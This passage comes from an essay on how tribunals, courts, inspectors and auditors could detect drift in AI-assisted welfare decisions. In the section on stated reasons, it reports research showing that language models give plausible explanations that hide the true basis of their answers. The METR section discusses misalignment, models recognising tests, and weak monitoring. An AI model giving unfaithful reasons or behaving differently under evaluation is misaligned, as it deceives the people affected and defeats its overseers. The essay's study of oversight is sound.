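A tribunal can do more if it has the power to decide the case afresh. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that Australia's federal tribunal must reach the "correct or preferable" decision. If the law allows several outcomes, the tribunal chooses the one it considers preferable. A member could therefore grant the sick man's waiver even though the refusal was lawful.

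This kind of review is an exception to the claim that every check compares decisions only with stated standards. It could also detect drift. Out of every 100 seriously ill people, the agency used to refuse 40 and now refuses 70. Suppose those 70 include the original 40, and tribunal members still weigh illness as the agency once did. If the people who appeal are typical of those refused, members would overturn 43 percent of the refusals they review (30 out of 70), up from none.

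In practice the signal could be much weaker. Perhaps few of the additional 30 would appeal, and members who see hundreds of refusals might start to think the new practice is normal.

### Group appeals and publication

After Robodebt, Australia replaced its tribunal with a new one that can treat a case as a sign of a wider problem. Its president can refer an important issue to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must usually consider in similar cases. Kyrou believes these and other new powers would have led the tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that an agency could still avoid a panel ruling by settling. But the president could then alert ministers and the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate systemic problems.

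Such a panel suits cases that share a legal question, such as whether averaging can prove a debt. Cases affected by drift are instead linked by a pattern in how they were decided. A panel that heard 200 refused waivers together could compare them with older decisions and see that illness now counted for less. With full merits powers, it could also say how much weight illness should get. But someone would first have to recognise that the 200 cases were part of the same pattern.

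Publishing decisions would help with that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that settle important points of law or affect policy. The new tribunal must now publish decisions that its president considers significant in these ways. This rule would have made Carney's ruling public, but it wouldn't cover a routine refusal of a waiver. To let outsiders look for drift, the tribunal would have to publish ordinary decisions too, without applicants' names.

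Even a published ruling may not change an agency's practice. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of calculating welfare debts. Two months later, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law.

### Searching appeal files for patterns

The 2024 Ombudsman's report recommends that agencies give senior staff quarterly figures on reversals, settlements, withdrawals and common themes in tribunal cases. It found that agencies learned especially little from cases that settled. Those cases matter because the ones that show a problem most clearly may settle before a tribunal describes it.

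The mix of appeals may reveal more about drift than their results do. In the hardship-grant example, if 2 percent of refused applicants appealed, there would be 100 appeals in both years, but the number from people with complex cases would rise from 50 to 90. An analyst could notice this even if every appeal failed, but would need old files and a record of which cases were complex. A publicity campaign could also produce the same rise without any drift.

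Appeal files also leave out people who never appeal. An agency could fill this gap by giving tribunal members a random sample of unchallenged decisions, including approvals, and asking what they would have decided. Ames and colleagues' results suggest that random selection alone won't be enough. The members would also need to be independent of the agency, be free to disagree with lawful decisions, and report to someone who could make the agency respond.

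## Judicial review: lawfulness and its limits

A tribunal with full merits powers can replace a decision it disagrees with, but a court conducting judicial review usually can't. Judges who find a decision unlawful normally send the case back for a new decision. The sick man was refused a debt waiver after the agency's decision system began to give illness less weight. To succeed in court, he would therefore need to identify a legal rule that the change broke and have evidence to prove the breach.

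### The questions an English court asks

English lawyers still sort the grounds of review as Lord Diplock did in the *GCHQ* case of 1984, into illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality.

Under the first heading, judges ask whether the agency had the power it used, understood the law and considered everything the law required it to consider. In *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), the House of Lords held that decision-makers must consider every relevant factor but may give each one any weight, including none, as long as the result isn't irrational. The man's complaint is about weight, so it would fail.

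He would have a better case if the system had stopped considering illness altogether. A human official can lawfully decide that a doctor's letter doesn't matter, but only after reading it. With a model, dismissing the letter and ignoring it may look the same from outside. The man's best evidence would be a test in which the agency reran several hundred old files without the medical letters. If no result changed, he could argue that the system ignored illness, but he would need the agency's cooperation or a court order for the test.

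Judges also treat using a power for the wrong purpose as unlawful. In *Padfield* (1968), a minister had refused to refer a complaint from milk producers to an investigating committee, and the House of Lords held that ministers must use their discretion to promote the aims of the Act that grants it. If managers had tuned the waiver system to save money regardless of hardship, their emails and instructions might prove an improper purpose, but drift that nobody intended leaves no such evidence.

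Procedural grounds include denying someone a fair hearing and failing to follow the agency's own published policy. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had published a policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners who faced deportation, but it secretly detained nearly all of them. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. A drifted system resembles a secret policy, but the man would need to show that it contradicts a definite published policy, and a promise to "consider serious illness" is too vague.

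His most promising argument may be based on the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people with protected characteristics such as race and disability. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty because the force never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant didn't have to prove that it was. Many serious illnesses count as disabilities, so the man could argue that the agency should have checked how a new version of its system treated disabled people. If he won, the agency would have to do the check, but it wouldn't have to restore the old weight. The people with irregular earnings who lost out in the example of the city's hardship grants couldn't use this argument, because irregular earnings aren't a protected characteristic.

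The last ground takes its name from *Wednesbury* (1947), in which a cinema challenged a rule that barred children under fifteen on Sundays. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule, and Lord Greene said that judges could intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Later judges have also struck down decisions that rest on a serious error of logic, and they examine decisions that affect fundamental rights more closely. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges can ask whether an interference with certain rights is proportionate.

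Claimants sometimes win on this ground against automated systems. In *Johnson* (2020), four working mothers showed that the monthly calculation for Universal Credit could count two pay packets in one month and none in the next because a payday had fallen on a weekend. The Court of Appeal held that the government's failure to fix this was irrational. The women could prove their case with payslips and a calendar, but the man can't prove that his refusal was irrational, because a reasonable official could have made the same decision. Statistics showing that the agency used to be more generous might not help him either, since the Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* (2018) that inconsistent treatment is not unlawful in itself. The agency could reply that both the old pattern and the new one were reasonable.

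### Arbitrary and capricious decisions in the United States

American courts also start with legal authority. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that judges must identify the statute that authorises an agency's action, and decide how far that statute extends, before they consider whether the agency used its power sensibly. At that second stage, the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to set aside any action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion".

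The leading case on those words is *State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because most manufacturers planned to use belts that owners could detach. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Under the Court's test, quoted in Pierce (2026), an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

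The judges test the explanation more than the result. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, noted that the agency could still scrap the whole requirement if it gave a rational explanation. The man's refusal letter mentions his illness and explains why the origin of the debt mattered more, so it would probably pass review.

Drift is more likely to break a rule from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must show that it is aware of the change and give good reasons for the new policy. An agency that hasn't noticed a change can't have acknowledged it. The man would need comparable decisions from before and after the change. He would also have to persuade the judges that a shift in a system's results counts as a change of policy even though no official adopted one. If he won, the agency could keep the new policy by announcing that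 illness now counts for less and defending the change, but the drift would then be public and an official would be answerable for it.

He would have to raise all this in a challenge to his own refusal. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court held that claimants under the Act must challenge particular agency actions and can't ask judges to improve a whole programme.

### Who can sue, and what the judges see

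To have standing in a US federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a ruling would probably remedy. A person whose application has failed can usually do so. A state or campaign group challenging a wider pattern may have to rely on predictions. Several states did this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a plan to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. The states had standing because undercounting noncitizen households by just 2 percent would have cost them federal money. They could use the Census Bureau's own research to show that the question would discourage people from responding. Opponents of a drifted system would have no such research if the agency had never measured the effect.

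English courts require claimants to have only a "sufficient interest", which campaign groups often have. But claimants must sue promptly, and within three months of the grounds for the claim arising. Each refusal starts a new time limit for the person refused, whereas a group challenging the gradual change itself would struggle to say when the change began.

Courts usually have little evidence to examine. American judges normally consider only the agency's explanation and the record behind it. English public bodies owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose the facts relevant to the claim, but a body that has never compared this year's refusals with last year's has no such comparison to disclose.

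Secrecy can help a claimant challenge a decision. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose annual Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor started using a proprietary algorithm. The court found that the contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given an individual rationale, and that this created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions. The woman could also compare her new award with her old one, which a first-time applicant can't do. A system that disclosed its factors and gave individual reasons would avoid the court's main objections even if its priorities had drifted.

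### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

In the census case, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed better citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence supported his choice and that he had explained it adequately, which would have been enough for him to win under *State Farm* alone.

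But the government had first submitted an incomplete record. After Ross added a memo showing that his department had approached the Justice Department about the request, the challengers obtained more than 12,000 further pages. These showed that he had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had looked for another agency to ask for it. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote that the voting rights rationale "seems to have been contrived". The Court voted five to four to send the decision back, and the question never appeared on the census.

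The dissenters thought this went too far. Justice Alito denied that judges had any authority to ask whether Ross had given his "real reasons" (WRAL, *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*). Murray also argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (2020) that the ruling was wrong and that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't forbid pretextual explanations.

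A model can give false reasons even if no official intends to deceive. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models of that time sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, a waiver system might refuse people because their hospital letters are in an unusual format, then justify the refusal with a sensible paragraph about how their debts arose.

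The census ruling would be hard to use against such a system. The Court confirmed that judges may normally look behind an agency's explanation only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Staff who honestly pass on a model's reasons show neither. The Court also held that judges can't reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated ones. A claimant could instead point to the Court's broader concern that the explanation didn't match the evidence, but would need proof of the mismatch. The challengers in the census case found that proof in officials' emails. For a model, the equivalent proof would come from testing whether its decisions change when someone changes the facts it cites.

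In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo recommends tests of this kind and says agencies should also check a model's citations against the file. Caputo notes that courts can't see into human officials' reasoning very well either. An earlier paper by Caputo, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually give courts a better guarantee of honest reasons than they have ever had with people. Even so, a truthful explanation of one case would show the weight given to illness in that case, but not that the weight used to be higher.

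### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, a division of the Council of State (Raad van State), upheld very harsh childcare benefit decisions for about eight years before it changed course. It then investigated its own conduct and published the results in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021).

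The benefit covers part of what working parents spend on childcare. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked afterwards, sometimes years later. If parents couldn't prove they had paid the full cost of a year's care, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The childcare law had no rule for parents who could account for only part of the money. The authority chose the strictest reading, known as "all or nothing", and the court accepted it in 2011 and 2012.

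The early cases made this reading look reasonable. Many of the parents could not prove any payment, some had fallen victim to dishonest childminding agencies, and one family could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. From 2015 the court increasingly saw parents who had proved all but part of their own contribution to the cost, and it applied the same reading to them. In one case that critics often cite, a parent who couldn't account for €190 had to repay thousands.

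Judges at the district court in Rotterdam had already begun to make repayments proportionate, and they wrote to the higher court to explain why. The higher court's judges discussed the letter but never replied. They debated the all-or-nothing reading intensively in 2014 and 2016 and kept it both times. But they softened its effects by limiting how far back the authority could reclaim money, telling it to overlook rounding differences, and steering about a hundred cases towards settlement. The higher court later concluded that these settlements, though fair to the families, had kept it from dealing with the underlying problem.

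The court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings on 23 October 2019. One concerned parents who had received €15,937 for 2015 and could not account for €8,016 of it. They would have owed the full amount under the old reading but owed roughly half under the new one. Parliament had not changed the law, but the judges reinterpreted the same provisions so that they could apply the general principle that a decision's harm must be proportionate to its purpose. They explained that the number of similar cases, along with reports from the national ombudsman and a government advisory council, had made the damage to families clear.

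In 2021 the court admitted that it could and should have changed course sooner, and apologised. More than sixty judges had taken part in the childcare benefit cases, and the court had issued 1,591 rulings. It found no single explanation for the delay. Its judges had greatly valued treating everyone alike, and some had found it hard to voice their unease about the results. The tax authority had assured them that parents could get affordable payment plans, which was not always true. Other courts handled debt collection, so these judges rarely saw what happened to families afterwards.

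The affair shows the risk of relying on courts to notice drift. The harm was much easier to see than drift would be, since the sums were in the files and the same rule produced them each time, yet the court took years to act. One of the worst practices, the tax authority's use of dual nationality in its risk profiles, never came before the court. Parents didn't raise it in their appeals, perhaps because they didn't know about it.

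But the affair is also evidence that judges can change a legal standard. They replaced this one without new legislation, and lawmakers then wrote proportionality into the benefits law. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues, in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, credit the 2019 rulings with returning the principle to the centre of Dutch debate about government and citizens. A court with this power could in theory hold that a drifted system gives illness too little weight. That would be harder than in the childcare cases, where the rule stayed the same while the families' mistakes became smaller, until the mismatch between the two was obvious. When a system drifts, the cases may look the same as before, and no written rule produces the harsher results.

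### The case for judicial restraint

Bolder judging is not a simple remedy, because it can bring judges into conflict with parliament. The Dutch parliament rejected proposals for a hardship clause when it passed the benefits legislation. During the years of strict rulings, its members also pressed ministers to be tougher on fraud and voted down a motion to soften the recovery of benefits. Judges who relaxed the rule in 2013 would have gone against the mood of the elected chamber, even though the court later decided that the law had allowed it. The court reports that critics accuse it of deferring too much to legislation in the childcare cases and too little in its rulings on nitrogen pollution.

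Judges also see only the people who sue. If the man's court decided that illness should count for more, the agency might have to refuse waivers to other people who had no chance to argue their side. In the census case, the Supreme Court held that a choice between reasonable policies under uncertainty "was the Secretary's to make". Rehnquist argued in *State Farm* that a new administration may reassess the costs and benefits of its rules because voters elected it.

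This argument is strong against a judge who wants to set the weight given to illness, but much weaker against one who only wants an official to set it. Ross answered to a president whom voters could remove, but nobody voted for the priorities a model acquired in an update. A judge who sends such a change back for an official to approve or reverse protects the elected government's authority over policy.

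Katyal defends a more active role for courts where the political process fails minorities, drawing on an American constitutional tradition that dates from 1938. She proposes that courts, or similar bodies, review the metrics used in AI systems and recommend against those that reflect unequal opportunities. This would address drift that harms a recognised minority, but would be less useful to people who share only irregular earnings or a recent hospital stay.

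### Proposals for reviewing AI-assisted decisions

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo's 2026 article proposes three changes to how courts review decisions made with such systems.

The first is a fuller record, which Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier. For each important system, the agency would document its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and every change made to it. The agency would also have to plan how to detect drift and decide in advance what would trigger a review. The dossier would become part of the record before the court, so the man could find out that the agency had changed models between the generous years and the strict ones. This would give him new evidence but no new legal ground. Because the agency would choose what to measure, the dossier might not show how the system treats people who have been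 ill.

The second proposal comes closest to catching lawful drift. If an update significantly changed outcomes, the factors behind them or the people affected, the agency would have to announce the change and explain its expected effects. Caputo's example is a disability system that switches from relying heavily on work history to relying on medical evidence. This could count as a material change even if the overall approval rate stayed the same. To detect such changes, the agency would run the old and new versions on the same test cases and compare the models' internal activity.

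A series of small updates could still avoid triggering a notice. If the threshold was five percentage points and each update lowered the waiver rate for sick people by two, fifteen updates would take the rate from 60 percent to 30. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor would prevent this. The trigger also depends on an update, so it could miss a shift caused by a change in the applicants rather than the model. Even when triggered, the rule would only require the agency to explain its new priorities, and the agency could keep them.

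Caputo's third proposal is "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system properly and independent auditors had confirmed this. Judges can check whether an audit took place more easily than they can check a model, and agencies would have a reason to pay for good audits. But the presumption would also apply to a system that had drifted in ways the auditors didn't check. This risk already exists with forensic software, where a court has counted compliance with a loosely worded standard in favour of admitting DNA evidence. Caputo would let claimants rebut the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed, but they would have to find the flaw without help from the audit.

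Even if a claimant proved drift, choosing a remedy would be difficult. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision made by a flawed system could harm people the flaw did not affect, and suggests that courts often leave the decisions in place while the agency corrects the problem. In the waiver example, the system refuses 70 of every 100 seriously ill people. An agency that still had the old version could rerun those 70 cases and identify the 30 people who would have received a waiver under it. If the agency had deleted that version, officials would have to decide how much illness should count and then reconsider all 70.

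## Open-ended inspection by human examiners

The man who wanted his debt waived couldn't show a court that the agency had become stricter, because he saw only his own file. An examiner who could read any of the agency's files could compare them without waiting for someone to complain or sue. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have worked roughly this way for decades, and several American politicians and AI companies now want something similar for AI.

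### What makes an inspection open-ended

An *open-ended inspection* is one whose mandate doesn't fix in advance what the examiners may look at or report. Suppose an examiner is asked to find out how the welfare agency treats people who owe it money. This examiner would have reason to read the medical evidence, while an auditor checking whether refusal letters went out on time would not.

The examiner also needs access that the agency doesn't control. Managers who choose the files will tend to choose tidy ones, even if they have nothing to hide. An examiner should be able to draw files at random, talk to staff in private and run old cases through the decision system. This takes time on site, because examiners often think of the useful questions only after learning how an office works.

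Open-ended inspection does little unless examiners can report a concern even when no rule has been broken. Otherwise, an examiner who noticed that illness now counted for less would have nowhere to record it.

### From reading files to a report

The examiner begins by reading without a checklist. Suppose they draw 200 waiver decisions from this year and 200 from two years ago, and one applicant in ten was seriously ill, or about 20 in each batch. If the agency waived 60 percent of ill applicants' debts two years ago and waives 30 percent now, the examiner would see about 12 waivers for ill applicants in the older batch and 6 in the newer one. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself, but someone reading the batches side by side might start to feel that hospital letters used to matter more.

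This is still only a hunch, because in groups of 20, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. If the examiner compared thirty features of the files and none had really changed, about three would still show a gap that wide.

The examiner therefore turns the hunch into a testable hypothesis, such as "the agency now waives fewer debts for people who were seriously ill". They test it on 400 files they haven't read from people who had been seriously ill, 200 from each year. If the hypothesis is right, they should find about 120 waivers in the older files and 60 in the newer ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

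There may still be an innocent explanation, such as this year's applicants being less ill or more to blame for their debts. To check, the examiner can compare people with similar illnesses and debts or, if the agency kept the old version of its system, run the same files through both versions.

In the report, the examiner then describes the change, the evidence and the explanations they ruled out, and asks whether anyone at the agency intended the change. The examiner doesn't need a criterion at the start, since a norm can come after the discovery.

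Unguided reading works best for changes that affect many people. If only one applicant in a hundred had been seriously ill, 200 files would contain about two such applicants, and the examiner would probably notice nothing.

### Undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that Iraq was not diverting the nuclear material it had declared. Its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

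After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991. It let the IAEA inspect undeclared sites, which a UN commission could choose with the help of foreign intelligence. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found weapon design documents and refused to give them up, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The IAEA oversaw the demolition of the main weapon design site in 1992.

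In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. More than 140 countries have accepted it.

Iraq shows how much a country can hide from inspectors who check only what it declares. But the inspectors had a clear standard to apply, because Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. They needed freedom to choose where to look, whereas an examiner looking for value drift also needs freedom to decide what is worth reporting. The inspectors in Iraq also got access from a defeated government. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

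Inspectors can also fail to convince people that nothing is wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

### "Unsafe or unsound" banking

American bank examiners can object to conduct that breaks no specific rule. Federal law lets regulators order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" but doesn't define the phrase. In 1966 John Horne, who regulated savings associations, told Congress that it meant conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that might lead to abnormal risk or loss. Examiners can also issue a *matter requiring attention*, a formal notice of a problem that the bank must fix.

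In October 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a narrower standard. They published the final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, and it took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

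| Examiners' conclusion | When they can reach it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | The conduct is imprudent and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm | Obey any order that follows, and perhaps pay a fine |
| Matter requiring attention | The conduct is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or it breaks a banking law | Fix the problem |
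| Supervisory observation | The weakness is less serious | Nothing |

For the first two categories, a material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund also counts. Prudence remains a matter of judgement because the regulators declined to publish a list of prudent practices.

Examiners can't demand a plan in response to an observation, track whether the bank acts on it, or escalate it merely because the bank keeps ignoring it. They may still use the underlying facts when they rate the bank.

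Supporters of the change complained that examiners spent too much time on paperwork and other non-financial matters. One argued that regulators had been making policy privately, one bank at a time, when they should have written public rules. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* argues that tying supervisory powers to material risk should reduce overreach and make examiners treat banks more consistently. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year.

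Opponents replied that written rules had failed to keep up with banks' products before the 2008 financial crisis. They also argued that once serious harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it, and that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The regulators answered that a matter requiring attention does not require harm to be that likely. In their view, examiners could have used one in 2022 to challenge a bank that was vulnerable to rising interest rates, as Silicon Valley Bank was before it collapsed in March 2023. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, but considers this unlikely.

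The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank offers evidence both for and against a stricter test for raising concerns. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The long list may have distracted everyone from the most important danger. But the Federal Reserve's own review also faulted its supervisors for not forcing the bank to fix the problems they had found, and a stricter test wouldn't solve that.

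The new rule makes it less likely that bank examiners will catch value drift. Some commenters asked the regulators to cover lawful harm to consumers, but the regulators replied that the statutes behind the rule did not give them that authority. If a bank's decision system lawfully began to refuse more people with irregular earnings, and the bank stayed profitable, examiners could offer at most an observation.

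### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. One of these is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an early exercise of this kind, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

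Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a chapter on *misalignment* in the company's own models, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It said it might be wrong if its models had stronger hidden abilities or recognised tests more often than it believed, or if some misbehaved only in particular situations that are hard to find.

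*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that section in October. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

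Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Non-public examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

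An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure might have passed the report. Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether the procedure could have revealed a problem, which is the kind of question an open-ended inspection allows. In other respects their review was far from open-ended, because they relied entirely on material Anthropic wrote and could not choose which records to examine or spend time inside the company for the review. Their reason for agreeing is also short-lived, since it will not apply once models become capable enough.

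METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive private data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and that the report had understated the speed-up. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the redacted information.

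The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't tell from them how much difference the access made. METR plausibly needed the data to challenge Anthropic's figures, because a reader with only a company's report can test its reasoning but not its measurements.

### Proposals for resident evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise, in which Amodei named METR as an example and cited the supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators would do the ordinary auditing work of checking whether the company kept its safety commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes, which leaves more room for judgement.

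On 30 November Amodei included resident evaluators in an outline for legislation, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reports. Congress has not passed any such law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December:

- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.
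- **The MONITOR Act**, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, since revised, a new official in the Commerce Department would license them, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

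Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would include fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, but that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

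For now, companies are acting under a voluntary accord that their leaders signed with Trump in September. The accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer can hire an auditor without letting them work inside the company or choose what to examine.

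Even a strong version of these proposals might do little about drift in a welfare agency, because an evaluator at the model's developer may never see the agency's instructions and data. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology has co-written a paper warning that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Somebody would need similar access to the agency to catch the waiver problem.

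### Cost and coverage

The imaginary examiner read 800 files. At half an hour each, one person would need 400 hours, or about ten weeks, to investigate one suspicion about one system. A government with hundreds of systems couldn't afford to do this for all of them every year. It could choose a few at random, so that every agency had some reason to expect a visit, but drift in the others might then go unnoticed for years. AI agents might do much of the reading more cheaply, though they bring problems of their own.

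Computing a metric takes almost no work once the software exists, so a sensible organisation would keep its metrics and use examiners to look for problems those metrics don't cover. When an examiner confirms a problem, the organisation can add a metric for it and have the examiner look elsewhere.

### Capture and shared assumptions

Examiners who spend months in an organisation may come to depend on its staff for information and goodwill. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside large banks. He found that the Fed's staff were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating examiners regularly should help, but each new examiner has to learn the organisation from scratch.

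Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with such ties might have to step aside. METR's October review is some evidence against capture, since it sharply criticised the report even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. But Anthropic chose not to block it, and a different company, or Anthropic under more pressure, might choose differently.

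An examiner with no ties to the people under inspection can still miss a problem by thinking like them. An examiner who was used to judging such software by its cost predictions, as the health algorithm's makers were, might have read thousands of files and found nothing strange. Adding a nurse or a former welfare claimant to an inspection team would bring in different assumptions. Team members should read the files separately before discussing them, so that the most senior person's view doesn't determine what the others see.

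### Acting on a concern that no rule supports

An examiner who can object to anything might abuse that power, for example by punishing a bank for lending to an unpopular business or pressing a welfare agency to adopt the examiner's own politics. Some supporters of the new banking rule hoped that limiting what examiners can object to would address "debanking", in which banks close the accounts of lawful customers. A federal appeals court raised a similar worry in 1981, in a case about a Louisiana savings association. The regulator had cited the possible loss of public confidence to justify intervening, and the judges warned that this reasoning "would result in open-ended supervision". They thought it would let the regulator police the fairness of the association's contracts with its customers.

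Letting examiners report freely but not punish removes much of this danger. But the inspected body can then ignore them, as banks may now ignore an observation. Similarly, Bogen told an interviewer that outside testers can't change an AI company's behaviour unless other tools back them up.

A legislature could require an agency to respond to an examiner's findings without requiring it to act on them. For example, the welfare agency might have 90 days to say whether it had meant to give illness less weight, and would have to publish its reply alongside the examiner's report. The agency, not the examiner, would decide how much illness should count, and it could reverse the change if it hadn't intended it. If it kept the change, intended or not, a minister would have to defend the decision in public.

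## Adversarial auditors and bias bounties

Resident examiners need the cooperation of the people they inspect, and no government or company will employ many of them. An *adversarial auditor* is an outsider who has a reason to find faults and chooses what to test. Academics, journalists, campaigners and hackers do this work. They don't need the organisation's cooperation, and a large group of them has a much wider range of assumptions than an inspection team. But they usually see less of the system, and most need a reason to spend their time on it.

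### How a bounty works

Software companies have long run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. A *bias bounty* pays them to report harmful or unfair behaviour. The sponsor, which could be the company that runs the system or a regulator, gives participants access to the system or a copy of it. The participants decide what to test and submit their evidence. Judges score the entries, and the sponsor pays for the best ones.

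Someone who only wants the money will keep looking as long as

p × R > c

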